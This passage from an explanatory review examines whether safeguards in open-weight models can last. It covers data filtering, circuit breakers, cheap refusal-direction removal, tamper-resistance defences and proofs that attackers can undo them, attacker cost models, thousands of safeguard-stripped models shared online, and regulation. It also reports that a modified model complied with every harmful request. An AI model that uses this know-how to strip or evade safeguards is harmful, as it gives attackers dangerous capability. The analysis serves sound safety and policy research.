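O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from earlier work on safety pretraining by Maini and colleagues. One had trained on ordinary text, the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, but it was substantially easier to manipulate with prompts containing examples of harmful requests and compliant replies.

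The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model trained without them has little to reconstruct it from. Insulting someone or agreeing to a request takes no specialised information, so a model can learn to do either from ordinary text. If this is right, filtering can't replace refusal training, and an attacker can still get a filtered model to help, though its help would be worse on the filtered subject.

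### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact if the user can put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models largely prevented this, because circuit breakers disrupt the processing of dangerous text wherever it comes from. The combination also improved resistance to several other attacks. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

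How much this matters depends on how much the model can help once it has the text. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought a filtered model with a search tool would give an attacker limited help, since the attacker could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien has since rejected this reasoning as too focused on the chatbots of the time. People who already know how to program get a great deal of help from AI agents, and an attacker with the right papers might too. O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture".

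A model that lacks dangerous knowledge could still be worse at finding and using dangerous material. Human experts search their own field better than novices, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

### Facts, fields and general skills

Filtering also has to remove what a developer wants to exclude without removing what the model needs. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing a whole scientific field can give durable protection, while removing a niche topic within one may not. A model that knows the rest of the field may be able to fill in a small gap. Readers of O'Brien's summary raised the stronger concern that a sufficiently capable model could work out the missing facts from general chemistry and biology. The experiments used 6.9-billion-parameter models, so they can't rule this out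 for much larger ones.

Results also vary with how developers filter training data. Casper and colleagues note that filtering was ineffective in tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss, but developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain why results differ.

Programming is an especially difficult case, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks while trying to preserve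 general programming skill.

The model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures. Filtering roughly doubled the failure rate, but the model still outperformed the company's previous model, and its programming skill would give an attacker a strong starting point for teaching it the skills it lacks.

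## The argument that no safeguard in open weights can last

Researchers have found ways around most of the safeguards that developers have built into open weights. A general argument holds that they always will:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can change any of them and run any computation with them.
2. The dangerous ability is in the weights.
3. Separating the safeguard from the ability costs far less than building the ability did.
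4. So anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove the safeguard.

The first premise is true by definition, and a developer can avoid it only by holding something back. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to do this: running some of the model's layers only on the developer's servers, tying the model to particular hardware, and encrypting it. They don't count these as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. Encryption is also far from practical for the largest open-weight models, which have trillions of parameters, because current methods handle models with only tens of millions. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes protecting only a small part of the weights, for example by freezing or encrypting it. But anyone who has the file can unfreeze frozen weights.

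Full control of the weights also limits how hard a safeguard can be to remove. If nothing else works, the holder can train an unprotected model and replace every protected weight with the new model's. No safeguard can therefore be absolute, but this route takes as much effort as building the ability from scratch. The dispute is over whether a much easier route always exists.

Removing ordinary refusals costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining does. Deleting the refusal direction from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5. But this evidence covers only the safeguards that researchers have tested so far. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues concluded from their work on TAR that progress on tamper resistance was tractable. Later attacks on TAR weakened the evidence for that view, but they did not prove that every future method must fail.

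Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose a model cost $100 million to build and its safeguard costs $1 million to remove. Removal is then 100 times cheaper than building the ability, as the argument requires, but few people could afford it. Whether removal is cheap depends on its actual price and who would have to pay.

### When the ability isn't in the weights

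A developer can make the second premise false by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker then has to teach the model that material, so the protection depends on how quickly the model learns it. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering useful but not unbreakable.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that missing information can't by itself guarantee slow learning. They measure information by how much a model's output reveals about the right answer. In their simplest example, the model receives a number $x$, which is either 1 or −1, and should repeat it. Its output is $ax$, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$. The output is then always 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The training loss is

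$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

Its slope at $a = 0$ is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, and the model is perfect.

The example is artificially easy because the input already contains the answer, which a question about an obscure virus would not. The proof rules out a guarantee based on this measure of information alone, but filtering may still slow attackers in practice, as the paper acknowledges.

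The same researchers also retested two of the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, one trained on strongly filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They fine-tuned both on questions from WMDP-Bio. In some runs they first rescaled part of the attention weights, which changed how fast the model learned but not its outputs. The table shows average accuracy over three runs of 293 steps.

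| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's apparent resistance was an artifact of how its weights were scaled. Their table only partly supports this. After rescaling, the filtered model was still six points behind on new questions, although three runs are too few to be sure of a gap that size. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, and training on multiple-choice questions may teach a model how to pick an option more than it teaches biology. But the result shows that part of a filtered model's resistance can disappear after a change that takes the attacker almost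 no effort.

### A formal limit on slowing down training

No general theorem establishes that every safeguard in open weights must fail. The closest result is narrower. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, consider defences that slow fine-tuning by making the loss curve more sharply. To see how that works, take a model with two weights and the loss

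$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(c\,w_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_2^2$$

A training step of size $\eta$ multiplies $w_1$ by $1 - \eta c^2$ and $w_2$ by $1 - \eta$. With $c = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, each step halves both weights, and training quickly approaches the minimum at zero. If the defender raises $c$ to 10, the same step multiplies $w_1$ by −49 and training diverges. To avoid this, the attacker has to keep $\eta$ below 0.02, so $w_2$ shrinks by less than 2 percent per step.

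Their own defence applies this idea to a language model. It greatly increases how far a few layers stretch certain vectors, then adds a layer after each one to cancel the increase, so the model's answers stay almost the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, once the increase was large enough, fine-tuning wrecked the model at every step size they tried. The defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so users lose one of the main benefits of open weights.

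The researchers then prove that an attacker can undo it. If $M$ is the largest factor by which any of the model's $n$ layers stretches a vector, the attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)\,n$ layers. For example, a layer that stretches a vector a million times can become three layers that each stretch it 100 times. The defender can raise $M$ enormously, but the attacker only needs a few more layers in response. In an experiment with one defended layer, undoing a 100,000-fold increase took one extra layer, and undoing a billion-fold increase took three.

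Defending every layer increased the computing resources an attacker needed. For a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker had to make the defended version 4 to 10 times larger, depending on the strength of the defence. At the strongest setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra memory and time would hardly affect a well-funded group, though they would inconvenience a hobbyist.

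The theorem assumes that the network is a chain of layers with inputs of limited size and no component that responds too abruptly to small changes, though the paper extends the result to other common designs. It applies to defences that slow training through the weights while leaving the model's behaviour essentially unchanged. The attacker must know enough to find and split the defended layers and be able to run the larger model that results. The threat model excludes attackers who train a new model from scratch or train one to imitate the original.

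The theorem therefore doesn't cover models that never learned the dangerous material or attacks that delete a direction without training. Rosati and colleagues leave open whether encryption or special hardware could provide stronger guarantees, but both would restrict what the holder can do with the weights. The proof supports the claim that removal takes little compute for one large class of defences, but it doesn't show that no safeguard can last.

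### Comparing removal with the attacker's alternatives

Since no safeguard is absolute, a more useful question than whether someone can remove it is what removal costs compared with the attacker's other options. *Guardrails Under Test* makes a similar comparison when it defines uplift as the margin between what a person could assemble from public sources and what a model gives them. An attacker who wants a certain ability will take the cheapest way to get it:

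$$C = \min(C_{\text{remove}},\; C_{\text{switch}},\; C_{\text{train}})$$

The three costs are for removing the safeguard, switching to an equally capable open model, and training an unprotected model. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Remove | Switch | Train | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals, equal model available | $100 | $300 | $20 million | $100 |
| Durable safeguard, equal model available | $50,000 | $300 | $20 million | $300 |
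| Durable safeguard, no equal model | $50,000 | – | $20 million | $50,000 |
| Extreme safeguard, no equal model | $500 million | – | $20 million | $20 million |

The durable safeguard makes removal 500 times more expensive. But if an equally capable model with weak safeguards is available, the attacker's cost rises only from $100 to $300. The safeguard has its full effect only when no such model exists. Raising the cost of removal past $20 million adds no protection, because training a new model is then cheaper. *Gradient Immunity* acknowledges this limit on the value of its own method.

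A single unprotected model can therefore undermine every other developer's safeguards, and nothing reliably prevents one from appearing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A durable safeguard may then only delay misuse. If a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards six months later, the delay is six months, which could still be long enough for software companies to repair flaws that the model can find.

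The same comparison can justify releasing a model, since a new model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring this marginal risk, but they also warn that small increases can add up over successive releases. Suppose each new model is 5 percent riskier than the one before, and every developer judges 5 percent acceptable. After 20 releases, the risk is $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7, times its starting level, although no developer approved an increase of that size.

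### How one edit serves everyone

The figures in the table apply only to the first attacker. Once that person shares the edited model, everyone else needs only to download it and have a computer that can run it. A safeguard that deters 99.9 percent of capable people can therefore still fail. Suppose 5,000 people are able to remove it, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one does is 99 percent. If a stronger defence made each person ten times less likely to do so, that chance would fall by a factor of only about 2.5, to 39 percent.

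The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Lack of skill matters less when people share models whose safeguards have already been removed.

People share many such edits. In May 2026, the radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. In July, the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. These figures count uploads, so they can include the same edited model many times in different sizes and file formats. They don't measure how many people use the models or what for.

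Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily fall under this rule, since its maker may not have designed it for any of these purposes. In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other models with similar marketing were still available in November, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

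GLM-5.3 is capable enough for the removal of its safeguards to matter. In September, Anthropic found that it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were gone.

Opinions differ on what the platform should do. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from unrestricted mass distribution. The developer of one removal tool replies that a model without refusals merely answers questions and need not be used maliciously. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction popularized the method, feels "a bit torn".

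Takedowns can't recall existing copies, but they make edited models harder to find. They are difficult to enforce at this scale, and Casper and colleagues report that hosting platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules. They describe methods for checking whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights, which could help platforms trace edited copies. They also give evidence that sharing has already caused serious harm outside text, as modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

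### Whether the law covers modified models

In the European Union and the United States, the rules mainly bind the companies that develop models and have much less effect on people who edit them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that most of the duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market.

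Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. According to an earlier Huxiu article, the EU's AI Act frees fully open models from some obligations, but not those classed as posing a systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The Act's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers can't easily monitor open weights after release. Özcan and colleagues report that it instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

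Someone who edits a released model is harder to regulate. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and deleting a direction takes almost none. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists product liability for those who deploy modified models, under a 2024 EU directive, as one possible response to the removal of safeguards. Liability could influence a company that builds an edited model into a product, but would hardly deter an anonymous uploader.

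In the United States, no enforceable federal framework specifically governed open-weight models as of July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Some states have since acted. Huxiu reports that California's SB 53 counts retraining toward a model's total computing power, and that an Illinois law covers development as well as deployment, though the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. Counting retraining could bring a company that heavily reworks an open model under the California law, but the count doesn't include deleting a safety direction, which involves no training.

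Stricter American rules would face legal and practical obstacles. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Licence terms are even weaker than these rules. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licences explicitly banned.

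### Whether to release a model

The argument for testing how a model behaves after tampering, before it is released, is that attackers won't use the version that ordinary tests measure. Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release.

Tse and colleagues propose three outcomes. If the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions, the developer would publish the weights in full. If the risk is tolerable only with further measures, the developer would restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of help with biological weapons, the developer would suspend the release. They propose the most intensive checks for models that exceed the best closed ones and much lighter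 checks for models well below the frontier.

Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, let selected security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start, but it didn't keep the model's hacking ability from people who removed its safeguards, as the copies on Hugging Face show. Staging gives lasting protection only if defenders use the delay to fix the weaknesses found during the early stages, or if the developer is willing to stop the release.

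Withholding a model's weights also has drawbacks. Outside researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and nearly all the research on refusal directions depended on having them. Hospitals and companies can run an open model without sending sensitive data to anyone else, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt one to their language. Open models also let smaller companies compete. Security teams can run them on their own machines to investigate attacks, as Hugging Face did when American commercial models refused its requests.

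Depending on closed models is risky too. Huxiu reports that US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026. The US government later lifted the controls, but the episode reminded European companies that a foreign supplier could suddenly cut them off.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights does not address the real weakness, because attackers can also fine-tune closed models through commercial services, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. Both kinds of model are vulnerable to fine-tuning, but the provider of a closed model can still screen the training data or shut down the service.

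Özcan and colleagues think openness should depend on demonstrated safety, and they caution that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence that future releases will be safe. Supporters of openness can reply that people already benefit from it, while much of the feared harm is still a prediction. The disagreement matters most for the few models that would give attackers an ability they can't get elsewhere. Developers can't take back such a model once its weights are public, whereas delaying it by mistake would lose months of benefits. Waiting helps less, however, if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model.
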